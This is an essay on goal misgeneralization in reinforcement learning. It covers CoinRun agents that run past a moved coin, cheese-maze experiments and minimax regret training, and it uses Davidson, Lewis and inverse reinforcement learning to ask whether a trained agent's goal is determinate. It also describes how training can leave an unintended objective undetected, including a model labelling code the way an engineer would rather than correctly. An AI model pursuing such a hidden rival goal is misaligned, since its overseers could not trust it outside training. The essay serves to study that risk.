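# Goal misgeneralization experiments and the indeterminacy of goal ascription

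## Agents, rewards and the ascription of goals

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in machine learning in which a trained system keeps its skills in unfamiliar situations but uses them for something other than what its designers rewarded. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, moving as skillfully as before.

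A goal ascription is a claim that a system has a certain goal, made to explain or predict what it does. While the CoinRun agent trained, getting the coin and getting to the end of the level required the same moves, so ascribing either goal explains its behaviour in training equally well. The agent later ran past the coin, which seems to support the view that its goal was to reach the end of the level. Some philosophers hold, though, that when two ascriptions do equally well, there may be no fact about which one is true. Deciding whether CoinRun is such a case takes some care.

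### How reward shapes an agent

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation (in CoinRun, the picture on the screen) and takes an action, such as a jump or a move to the right. The environment then changes and returns a reward, which is just a number. A reward function $R: S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}$ assigns a reward to each combination of a state, an action and the resulting state. In CoinRun, touching the coin earns a positive reward and everything else earns zero.

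An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Here the policy is a neural network, a calculation with many adjustable weights. Training gradually changes the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Software generates the levels, 100,000 in most of these experiments, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few routes.

Langosco and colleagues used an actor-critic method, which trains two connected networks at once. The actor is the policy, which chooses the actions. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come from the present situation, and training uses these estimates to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The two networks share the layers that process the image but have separate outputs. After training, the actor alone controls the character. The critic still matters for ascribing goals because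 a researcher looking inside the system for what it "values" would naturally examine the critic, and in CoinRun the actor and the critic favoured different things.

Chance also affects which network training produces. The random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, fixes the initial weights and the random draws during training, so the same procedure yields a different network with a new seed. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how two settings of the weights can both score well in training and yet behave differently elsewhere. Training may find either one, depending on the seed and on inductive biases, the tendencies of a given network design and training method to favour some solutions over others.

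Rewarding an agent for reaching a coin does not mean that the agent wants the coin. Training uses the reward to adjust the network's weights, but the CoinRun agent never observes it. The network takes in one image at a time, with no memory of earlier ones, and the reward does not appear in the image. The researchers keep the weights fixed during the tests, so missing a coin does not change the agent. Successful training shows at most that the policy's actions earn reward in levels like the training levels. It does not show that the policy contains a representation of the coin, let alone of the reward. Langosco and colleagues draw a comparison with evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly care about other things, such as food and love.

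### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Both standard definitions of goal misgeneralization exclude an agent that merely becomes incompetent in a new environment. An agent that flails or gets stuck has lost a capability, and no one would say it has the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues reserve the term for an agent that earns little reward off-distribution (in situations of a kind that training did not include, or included very rarely) because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". They call the designers' reward function $R$ the intended objective, and the one the agent appears to optimize, $R'$, the behavioural objective. In CoinRun, touching the coin is the intended goal. Reaching the end of the level is a rival goal, meaning another goal that fits the agent's training behaviour. The designers rewarded the agent for touching the coin, as they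 intended, so the failure was not due to a mistake in the reward.

"Appears to optimize" needs a test, and Langosco and colleagues take one from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the record of one run. On the agent hypothesis, the run came from something pursuing one of many possible reward functions $R$. On the device hypothesis, it came from a fixed rule $d$ with no goal behind it. Each hypothesis assigns the run a probability by averaging over its candidates, with weights $\eta$ for how plausible each candidate was beforehand:

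$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d).$$

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average over its test runs.

Langosco and colleagues tested this calculation on runs they constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. After the goal had moved, the calculation gave a run that took the shortest path to the goal's old position a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. The probability was 0.0674 for a run that wandered at random until it reached a memorized route. The calculation can therefore distinguish misdirected skill from lost skill, at least in a toy world where the only candidate goals are the grid squares and the moving target. The researchers concede that in larger environments a useful prior is hard to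 define and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. For CoinRun, they propose the rival goal as a hypothesis that fits their observations.

The same apparatus can rank particular goals against each other. By Bayes's rule, the odds between two goals after a run are

$$\frac{\eta_{\rm agt}(R_1 \mid \tau)}{\eta_{\rm agt}(R_2 \mid \tau)} = \frac{p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R_1)}{p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R_2)} \cdot \frac{\eta_{\rm agt}(R_1)}{\eta_{\rm agt}(R_2)}.$$

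If every training run is equally probable whether the agent's goal is the coin or the end of the level, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between the two goals are unchanged. Any preference between them then comes from the prior, a judgement made before the agent has done anything that one sort of goal is more likely than another. In the grid world, Langosco and colleagues gave every candidate goal the same prior weight.

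Shah and colleagues, at DeepMind, wanted a definition that would cover all kinds of learning systems, and theirs does not use priors. Behaviour is consistent with a goal, in a given setting, if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well there. Training goals are those consistent with the system's behaviour in training, and test goals are those consistent with its behaviour in the test. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test, the system is capable of achieving the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. "Capable" means that the system could learn to do the task well with little tuning, compared with the training needed to learn it from scratch.

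In one experiment, an agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner bot that knew the order led the way. In the test, the researchers swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and collected repeated penalties, even though its observations included its past reward. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Only the first failure counts as goal misgeneralization, because the agent was still pursuing one of the goals that fit its behaviour in training. Both "visit the spheres in order" and "follow the partner" fit that behaviour, but only "follow the partner" fit what the agent did with the new partner.

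The two definitions can disagree, for example about an agent that could learn to fetch a moved coin only by retraining from scratch. Its direct run to the end of the level would meet the definition of Langosco and colleagues but not that of Shah and colleagues, who would classify it as a loss of capability. Neither definition requires anything inside the agent that corresponds to a goal. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that they require no internal representation of a goal and no desire to pursue it, and that several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour. They also define goals relative to a setting, and accept that a system therefore has no unique "revealed objective".

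Under this second definition, the CoinRun agent had both goals in training, getting the coin and reaching the end of the level. That answer is reasonable for someone who needs to spot failures, but it doesn't address the idea that moving the coin showed the agent had been pursuing the end of the level all along. Assessing that idea requires an account of what makes a goal ascription true.

### Radical interpretation

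Radical interpretation is the project of working out what someone believes, wants and means with no prior knowledge of their mind or language. Donald Davidson developed it in the early 1970s from an idea of W. V. O. Quine's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that the interpreter faces a circular problem, because nobody can tell what a stranger's words mean without knowing what the stranger believes, or identify the beliefs without understanding the words. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, by which the interpreter treats others as largely consistent, and as holding beliefs that the interpreter considers largely true, wherever that is plausible. If a stranger makes the same sound whenever a rabbit appears, the interpreter takes the sound to be about rabbits, and revises that reading if the rest of the stranger's behaviour stops making sense.

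Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, widened the problem. He imagined a man, Karl, and an interpreter who knows every physical fact about him, including his history, his smallest parts and the causal dependences among them. From these facts, the interpreter must derive Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Lewis was asking what makes it true that Karl wants one thing and not another, or in his words, "how do the facts determine these facts?" He did not intend the exercise as advice for investigators.

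Two of Lewis's constraints do the most to determine which beliefs and desires an interpreter should ascribe to Karl, the agent being interpreted. The Rationalization Principle requires that they give Karl good reasons for what he does. Of the options open to him, the one he takes should have the highest expected utility. Lewis's version of charity requires that Karl believe and desire what he ought to, with allowance for errors that anyone with his evidence and training would have made. Lewis later added eligibility, which favors ascribing beliefs and desires with natural contents over ones with gerrymandered contents.

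*Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023) reconstructs Lewis's mature theory from his scattered papers. An interpretation pairs a probability function $P$, which represents the agent's beliefs, with a utility function $U$, which represents its basic desires. Roughly, the pair fits an agent if, for any evidence $e$ the agent might receive, the agent would then do whatever maximizes expected utility by $U$ and by $P$ updated on $e$. Fit therefore depends on the agent's dispositions, meaning what it would do in a situation whether or not that situation ever arises. How the CoinRun agent would behave in a level with a moved coin bears on its interpretation even if nobody ever builds that level.

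An interpreter can maintain that the agent wants the coin even as it runs past one by ascribing a mistaken belief, for instance that coins are only ever at the right-hand end. Charity counts against ascribing this mistake, since the coin is plainly visible in the image. But Lewis's version of charity makes allowance for the agent's history, and every coin in this agent's history stood at the end of a level, so ascribing an excusable error instead of an unexpected desire does not obviously violate charity. Similarly, in Davidson's example, someone who calls emeralds "blue" may mean green by the word or may be wrong about emeralds.

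Lewis's scheme suits CoinRun agents better than Davidson's in one respect. The agents do not speak, and Lewis's preferred method settles beliefs and desires first and treats speech as just more behaviour. The two philosophers also differ over what data the interpreter starts with. Chalmers (2025) observes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Davidson in effect begins from facts about behaviour and Lewis from all the physical facts, so on Lewis's approach the mechanisms inside a network could help determine what it believes and wants. Elliott reports that Lewis came to think his own 1974 paper too behaviouristic about this, since he took beliefs and desires to be inner states that cause behaviour.

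### A gap in the evidence or a gap in the facts

A man has lunch every Thursday at the café where his sister works. Does he go for the food or for her company? Someone who knows only about the Thursdays cannot tell. Perhaps he would follow her if she took a job across town, and the observer merely lacked the evidence. That is underdetermination: the evidence at hand does not settle which ascription is true, though there may be a fact of the matter. Or perhaps he has never cared more for the one than for the other, and what he would do if she left hangs on the weather. Then it may be that nothing about him makes "for the food" true rather than "for her company", or the reverse. That is indeterminacy: there is no fact of the matter about which ascription is true, whatever the evidence. (He might also go for both, which would be a perfectly definite fact.)

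Quine and Noam Chomsky disagreed about this difference. Quine had argued that rival translations of a foreign language could fit everything its speakers were disposed to say. Chomsky objected, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* recounts, that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that the choice between translations stays open even when all the facts about nature are settled, so no fact could make one of them right. His premises about translation remain in dispute, but his reply supplies a usable test. The CoinRun agent's training runs fit two goals, but its goal is indeterminate only if both ascriptions are still equally good given all the facts about its dispositions, training history and weights.

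Lewis accepted that standard, under which attitudes are indeterminate wherever the physical facts fail to determine them. But he doubted that two interpretations with different beliefs or desires could both satisfy every constraint perfectly. If someone proved that all the known constraints allowed two such interpretations, he wrote, that would only prove that a constraint was missing. He called this a credo, and an opponent can answer that there are no more constraints to find. Lewis was readier to admit indeterminacy where no interpretation fits perfectly and several imperfect ones balance the constraints differently, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. Trained networks look more like this second case, since their behaviour seldom matches any simple goal without exception.

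Such a tie would leave the agent's goals only partly indeterminate. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, held that when several best schemes of interpretation conflict, a person's attitudes are indeterminate to the extent of the conflict. Both of two tied ascriptions for the CoinRun agent would still include trying to get past the obstacles and move right. Under the device hypothesis, the agent has no goal, which is different from its goal being indeterminate between two.

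Other philosophers are less troubled when rival interpretations fit equally well. Davidson, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compared such interpretations to the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales, two ways of recording the same facts. The comparison works only for interpretations that agree on everything the agent would do, which excludes the coin and the end of the level, since they require different moves once the coin is somewhere else. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a system as a rational agent because doing so predicts its behaviour, inspired the definition by Shah and colleagues. Dennett accepts that two interpretations may predict behaviour equally well, and denies that any deeper fact then decides between them.

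*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, raises the same worry about current AI agents, that incompatible sets of beliefs and desires might satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well. It concludes that philosophers must either reject this approach to attitudes or find stricter constraints. Goal misgeneralization experiments are a good place to look for an actual case, because an artificial agent is closer to Lewis's Karl than any human is. Researchers can copy every weight, rerun the training and test the agent in any level they build, though interpreting the weights is harder.

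In CoinRun, getting the coin and reaching the end of the level called for the same behaviour in all, or nearly all, training levels. If the agent was already disposed to run past a moved coin before anyone moved one, then the gap was only in the evidence, and a new level could show which goal fit the agent better. If the agent's dispositions, history and inner workings also favoured neither goal, there would be no fact about which goal it had. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that the wrong goal can remain approximately optimal even when training includes situations in which the goals diverge, provided such situations are rare enough.

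## What it means for two goals to be tied in training

CoinRun can be reduced to a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6 from left to right. The agent starts in cell 3 and can step left or right. Its designers reward it for touching a coin, which in training always lies in cell 6, at the right-hand end. Every step towards the coin is also a step towards the right-hand end, so the two goals are tied in these levels. The designers want to know whether training will eliminate a policy that pursues the right-hand end, while an interpreter wants to know which goal the agent has. Two goals can be tied for the designers' purpose but not for the interpreter's.

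### Exact ties

Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ under a goal $R$. This is the total reward the policy can expect to collect there, with later reward counting for slightly less than earlier reward. A policy is optimal for a goal in a level if no other policy has a higher expected return. Writing $R$ for the intended goal and $\tilde{R}$ for the rival goal, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines a non-distinguishing level as one in which

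$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

This means that every policy optimal for the rival goal is also optimal for the intended one. The corridor with the coin in cell 6 meets this condition, because the policies that reach the end soonest are the ones that reach the coin soonest.

The condition only has to hold in one direction. Suppose the coin lies in cell 5 and the run continues after the agent touches it. Every policy that reaches the end as soon as possible passes through cell 5, so it also touches the coin as soon as possible, and the level is still non-distinguishing. But a policy that goes straight to the coin and then stays put is also optimal for the coin, and it never reaches the end. The one-way condition suits the designers' question. The reward in this level does not discourage a policy that heads for the end, so the level cannot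 help them. An interpreter could still learn from it, since an agent that stopped in cell 5 would be hard to describe as pursuing the end.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use a stricter condition that treats the two goals alike. The paper is about training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, even about matters its developers cannot check. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both objectives have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. In one of their examples, a system learns to label code as correct or incorrect from labels supplied by a human engineer. As long as the engineer makes no mistakes, "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" have the same optimal policies. The two goals require different labels for code whose faults are too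 subtle for the engineer to notice.

For goal ascription, an exact tie should mean this two-way condition. Tied ascriptions are supposed to fit the agent's behaviour equally well. With the coin in cell 5 they might not, because what the agent does after touching the coin is evidence about its goal. CoinRun provides no such evidence in training, since a run ends when the agent touches the coin.

Friedl and colleagues also prove a general result about such ambiguity. Suppose a training method may produce any agent that is optimal on the training distributions, and the environment is ambiguous between the intended objective and another that diverges from it badly outside those distributions. Then the method may produce an agent that pursues the other objective there. Such an agent acts optimally during training, so nothing in training excludes it. The result assumes that the method may produce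 any optimal agent, but real training methods have inductive biases, and a particular method might produce the misdirected agent nearly always or hardly ever.

### Approximate ties

In some training levels, the designers might put the coin in cell 0, where a policy that walks to the right-hand end and stays there never touches it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls a level distinguishing, for a margin $C$, if some policy that is optimal for the rival goal falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return for the intended goal. The definition requires only some such policy, because another could reach the end just as well and then walk back for the coin. Two goals are approximately tied when $\alpha$, the share of training levels that are distinguishing, is small but above zero.

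How small the share $\alpha$ of distinguishing levels in training must be depends on how well training works. Training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it can end with any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's first theorem covers the case $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. In that case, some policy passes training but is afterwards optimal for the rival goal and falls more than $\beta C$ short on the intended one, where $\beta$ is the share of levels after training that are distinguishing.

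The proof compares losses. A policy that pursues the rival goal everywhere loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot 0 + \alpha \cdot 1 = \alpha \le \varepsilon.$$

If the coin is in cell 0 in one corridor level out of a hundred, a policy that always goes right loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that tolerates an error of 0.01 may not remove it. A policy that always goes for the coin also meets this tolerance, and the theorem does not predict which policy training will find.

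The researchers tested how often standard training, which draws levels from a fixed mixture, leads to the wrong goal. In their cheese-in-the-corner environment, a mouse moves through a randomly generated maze and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. The rival goal is to reach the top left corner. They mixed levels with the cheese in that corner and levels with the cheese elsewhere. The share with the cheese elsewhere ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested each agent on 256 levels with the cheese away from the corner. Agents from standard training still went for the corner until about 10% of their training levels had the cheese elsewhere.

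That threshold varies between environments. In a second environment, the mouse had to reach cheese that usually lay on a dish, and standard training produced agents that followed the cheese when it was away from the dish in 1% of levels. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough. The theorem gives a condition under which a policy with a rival goal can survive training, but the percentage at which such policies stop appearing in practice depends on the environment, the network and the length of training.

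The paper's remedy is to train on the levels where the agent's return falls furthest below the best possible return. This shortfall is the policy's regret in that level. Minimax expected regret training aims to minimize a policy's expected regret when an adversary chooses the levels. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy has no regret in any level, so any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum has an expected regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mixture of levels. An agent that ignores the cheese cannot meet that standard, however rare the distinguishing levels were in the original mixture, because the adversary can choose those levels every time.

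In practice, the adversary is a program that estimates regret and replays high-regret levels. A more advanced version also edits those levels to make similar ones. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, every regret-based method produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of the original levels were distinguishing. The most advanced combination, which edited levels and calculated the best possible return exactly, worked in all three of the paper's environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%.

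The methods had limits. When the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels, the adversary had none to replay and could prevent the failure only by creating some through edits. The best possible return can also seldom be calculated exactly, so researchers usually substitute the best return the agent has achieved in that level. This estimate is too low if the agent has never done well there. In the third environment, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, the level-editing method with this substitute did worse than standard training.

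Training on levels that distinguish the two goals removes the tie, but it produces a different agent, so it cannot show which goal the original agent had. It also requires a reward that is correct in those levels, which means the designers must already have decided what they want the agent to do there.

The researchers also tested the agents in a single maze, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed while moving the cheese to 122 different positions. As the share of distinguishing levels rose, or the training method became more advanced, the agents reached the cheese in more of these positions. An agent partway through this progression reaches the cheese in some positions but not in others, so neither "cheese" nor "corner" describes all of its behaviour.

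Approximate ties matter less to an interpreter than to the designers. If 1% of 100,000 training levels are distinguishing, anyone can run the finished agent in those 1,000 levels, where the two goals require different moves, and see what it does. Training averages over all the levels, so it can leave a consistent failure in a few of them uncorrected, but an interpreter can examine those few separately.

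### The odds between two goals

Watching the agent in a single informative level can tell us more about its goal than watching it in any number of tied ones. For example, suppose that an agent with either goal steps towards it with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1. Suppose also that the agent sees where the coin is, so it can't want the coin but be mistaken about its position.

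With the coin in cell 6, three steps to the right have probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$ under both "coin" and "end", so the likelihood ratio is 1. Over a thousand such runs it is $1^{1000} = 1$. Slips don't change the ratio either, since a step to the left has probability 0.1 under both goals. An interpreter who starts out thinking "coin" is a hundred times likelier than "end" will end with the same odds, however long the training record is.

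Now the coin goes in cell 0 and the agent again takes three steps to the right. Under "end" the probability is still 0.729, but under "coin" each of those steps is a mistake, and the probability is $0.1^3 = 0.001$. Starting from odds of 100 to 1 for the coin, the interpreter gets

$$\frac{P(\text{end} \mid \text{run})}{P(\text{coin} \mid \text{run})} = \frac{0.729}{0.001} \times \frac{1}{100} = 7.29.$$

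One run has turned odds of 100 to 1 for the coin into odds of 7.29 to 1 for the end. A second run like it would raise them to more than 5,000 to 1. An interpreter with a different prior would need more or fewer runs, but any two interpreters who gave both goals some chance would shift their odds in the same direction by the same factor.

The run does not favour "end" over every alternative, however. One alternative is the gerrymandered goal "the coin in levels seen in training, otherwise the right-hand end", which calls for steps to the right whether the coin is in cell 6 or cell 0. The probability of the new run is 0.729 under this goal too, so its odds against "end" are unchanged. No position of the coin in this corridor will separate the two, because the coin was at the right-hand end in every training level and so the gerrymandered goal always calls for going there. The two ascriptions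 differ in content, since only one mentions the coin, but they predict the same behaviour.

Other gerrymandered goals are easier to separate from "end". "The end when the coin is in cell 0 or cell 6, otherwise the coin" also fits the first test, and a run with the coin in cell 1 would be evidence against it. But an interpreter can always replace it with a goal that makes an exception for cell 1 as well. The corridor has few enough cells to test them all, but the exceptions could then concern the colour of the walls or the date. After each test, some gerrymandered goal still fits all the runs so far and differs from "end" in a situation that nobody has tried.

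An interpreter's reasons for dismissing such goals must therefore come from the prior, which might depend on how simple or natural a goal is, or on what kind of goal training tends to produce. The agent's behavior when the coin was moved was strong evidence against "coin" because the interpreter was comparing it with "end". That behavior gave no reason to prefer "end" to the gerrymandered goals that predicted the same behavior.

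### Agents and devices

The corridor calculation also took for granted that the agent had a goal. The bare rule "step right", with the same one-in-ten slips and no goal behind it, gives three steps to the right a probability of 0.729 wherever the coin is. The agent and device hypotheses that Langosco and colleagues used to define goal misgeneralization address this problem, and they come from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. An interpreter who gives the two hypotheses equal weight at the start should, after a run $\tau$, give the agent hypothesis the probability

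$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\rm agt}(\tau)}{p_{\rm agt}(\tau) + p_{\rm dev}(\tau)}.$$

Orseau and colleagues used a small grid with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. The agent hypothesis is that the system takes an optimal action for its goal with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the rate of mistakes, which was 0.1 in the corridor. The device hypothesis is that the system reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. Both hypotheses average over many candidates, so finding one goal or rule that fits after the fact is not enough to favour either.

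The results mostly match ordinary judgement. A system that went straight to the magenta balloon was classified as an agent. So was one that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, because a simple reactive rule would have been unlikely to get there. A system that ran in circles and one that followed the walls were both classified as devices. For the wall-follower, the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn" predicted its moves better than any of the four candidate goals did. An observer might have said that it wanted to avoid walls, but that goal was not among the four, so the choice of candidates matters here.

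The grid test by Langosco and colleagues included four kinds of run. The table gives the negative logarithm of each run's probability under each of the two hypotheses, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Kind of run | Agent hypothesis | Device hypothesis | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target in its usual square; shortest path to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Target moved; shortest path to its usual square | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
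| New starting point; random steps until the run meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Target moved; shortest path to its new square | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second and fourth rows describe opposite outcomes for the designers, but Langosco and colleagues get the same probability of an agent for both. The calculation detects goal-directedness, meaning that some candidate goal predicts the run much better than simple reactions do. It does not by itself identify the goal, because $p_{\rm agt}$ is a sum over all the candidates and a high total can come from any of them.

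To identify the goal, an interpreter has to look at the separate terms of that sum, where the tie from training reappears. In the first row, each step has the same probability under "go to the usual square" as under "go to the target", so no run of that kind could have confirmed or corrected the equal priors the researchers chose.

Orseau and colleagues found a brief tie of this kind within a single run. Their system changed targets partway through, and from about step 3 to step 19 its moves were evidence against the magenta balloon being its target but did not show which of the other balloons was, because the paths to them had not yet diverged.

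They average over every value of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1 instead of fixing it at 0.1, and so include values at which an agent nearly always does the wrong thing. Suppose the only evidence from the corridor is one run of three steps to the right, with the coin in cell 0. All three steps are correct under "end", which gives an average of $\int_0^1 (1-\varepsilon)^3\,d\varepsilon = \tfrac14$, and all three are mistakes under "coin", which gives $\int_0^1 \varepsilon^3\,d\varepsilon = \tfrac14$. An agent whose goal is the coin but that nearly always moves the wrong way therefore explains the run as well as a competent agent whose goal is the end.

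The training runs break this deadlock, though they could not separate the goals on their own. They show that the agent is competent at pursuing whichever of the two goals it has, so persistent mistakes in the new level become hard to believe. If there were $n$ perfect training runs and the rate of mistakes stays the same, the new run favours "end" by a factor of

$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-\varepsilon)^{3n+3}\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^1 (1-\varepsilon)^{3n}\,\varepsilon^{3}\,d\varepsilon} = \binom{3n+3}{3}.$$

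That is 1 with no training runs, 20 after one and 5,456 after ten. The calculation assumes that competence carries over from the old levels to the new one. If moving the coin might also have confused the agent, the run is weaker evidence about its goal. Experiments on goal misgeneralization therefore have to show that the agent still moves skilfully when it misses the reward.

### Rewards that behaviour leaves open

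Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. It is known to have no unique answer in a single environment. Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two reasons for this in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Amin and Singh call the first kind representational unidentifiability. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change which policies are optimal in any environment. An agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states behaves like one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard these as the same incentives in different units, much as Davidson regarded some rival interpretations as the same facts on different scales. They also include constant rewards in this category. If an agent gets the same reward whatever it does, every policy is optimal,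 so the hypothesis that it is indifferent to everything fits any behaviour.

Indifference is easier to rule out once the interpreter considers how probable the behaviour was. An agent that did not care where it went in the corridor would step right half the time, so it would take three steps to the right with probability 0.125, compared with 0.729 for an agent whose goal was "coin" or "end". Ten such training runs favour either goal over indifference by a factor of more than 45 million. Training behaviour is therefore strong evidence that the agent is pursuing something to the right, but no evidence about which of the two tied goals it is pursuing.

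Experimental unidentifiability is the more interesting problem for goal ascription. It occurs when the behaviour observed so far is optimal under two reward functions that would require different behaviour in some other environment. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization can arise from this kind of ambiguity.

Amin and Singh show that this second kind can be removed in principle. Each environment in which an observer watches an optimal agent rules out the reward functions inconsistent with the agent's behavior there. If the experimenter can change at will how actions lead from one state to another, a few well-chosen environments are enough to recover the reward function, apart from its units, unless the agent really is indifferent. On this view, the tie in training is ordinary underdetermination, which more experiments can resolve.

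The proof assumes that the agent has a single reward function over a fixed set of states and behaves optimally for it in every environment. If a network has no such reward function, the method can't recover one. A trained CoinRun agent is not optimal everywhere, and the mice that reached the cheese from some positions but not others don't obviously have one simple reward function that stays the same across levels. The theorem shows that experiments could settle which reward function an ideal agent has, but someone who suspects that there is no fact about a real agent's goal will question whether that agent is close enough to the ideal for the theorem to apply.

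Other results limit what an observer can infer when experiments are restricted to one environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a slippery grid. An agent that tries to go right there moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward function pays 3 for a move straight right, −3 for a move straight left and nothing for anything else. A second pays −1 for straight right, 1 for straight left, 2 for either diagonal to the right and −2 for either diagonal to the left. (The figures are illustrative.) Trying to go right then earns an average of 1 under both:

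$$\tfrac13(3 + 0 + 0) = 1, \qquad \tfrac13(-1 + 2 + 2) = 1.$$

Under both reward functions, trying to go left earns −1 and trying to go up or down earns 0. No behaviour on the slippery grid can distinguish them. If the floor dries and every move goes in the intended direction, the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues had already proved the general version in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). Given any reward function and two sets of dynamics (the rules for where each action leads), one can choose any average rewards for the second set wherever it differs from the first. Some reward function will produce those averages under the second set while giving every action the same average reward as the original under the first. So reward functions that are indistinguishable in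 one environment can differ arbitrarily where the dynamics change. Skalse and Abate add that even a change at a single state removes any guarantee that a reward function inferred from the old behaviour is roughly right for the new environment.

The proof requires rewards that depend on where an action leads, so this particular freedom disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and the action taken. Many of the reward functions it shows to exist are also as contrived as the gerrymandered goals in the corridor, and an interpreter with a prior against contrived goals could discard them.

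Moving the coin is also a different sort of change, because the rules of movement stay the same but the agent starts in a situation it never met in training. For such cases, Skalse and colleagues prove the simpler result that runs from the usual starting situations place no constraint on the reward for transitions those runs can never reach. The training record is therefore compatible with any reward in a level with the coin in cell 0, which leaves room for gerrymandered goals.

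Their results also bear on how much we can learn about an agent's goal from its mistakes. The behaviour of a perfectly optimal agent is compatible with any change to the reward that leaves the best actions the same. If an agent instead makes mistakes less often when they lose more reward, its behaviour narrows the possibilities further, because the frequency of each mistake is evidence of how much reward it loses. Two goals with the same optimal policies could therefore still imply different patterns of error for an imperfect agent. CoinRun agents do sometimes die or get stuck in levels of the kind they trained on, so these failures might help to separate goals that are tied when we look only at successes. But this works only if the frequency of a mistake depends on how serious it is by the agent's own goal, and an agent may fall to an enemy simply because it is bad at jumping.

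## CoinRun: the coin, the end of the level or moving right

Trained CoinRun agents sometimes fail ordinary levels, but these failures are poor evidence about their goals. *Understanding RL Vision*, a study of one such network, reports that it failed about one level in 200 and traces several of the failures step by step. In one, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw from view until the agent was in the air. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. Either death would have been as bad for an agent pursuing the coin as for one pursuing the end of the level. Levels with a moved coin provide better evidence, though the rules of the game affect how much.

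### The game and the moved coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents play levels they have never seen. A level ends when the agent touches the coin, dies or runs out of time after 1,000 steps. A near-perfect player needs 50 to 500 steps to reach the coin. At each step the agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel image centred on its character, so it sees only the part of the level around it.

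The narrow view matters because the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained had no memory, so it kept no record of a coin that had scrolled out of view. Running past a coin is therefore evidence against the coin as the agent's goal only while the coin is in view.

Touching the coin ends the level, and during training the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so the agent never spent time there after arriving. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent can reach the end with hundreds of steps left, and training neither rewarded nor discouraged anything it might do in that time.

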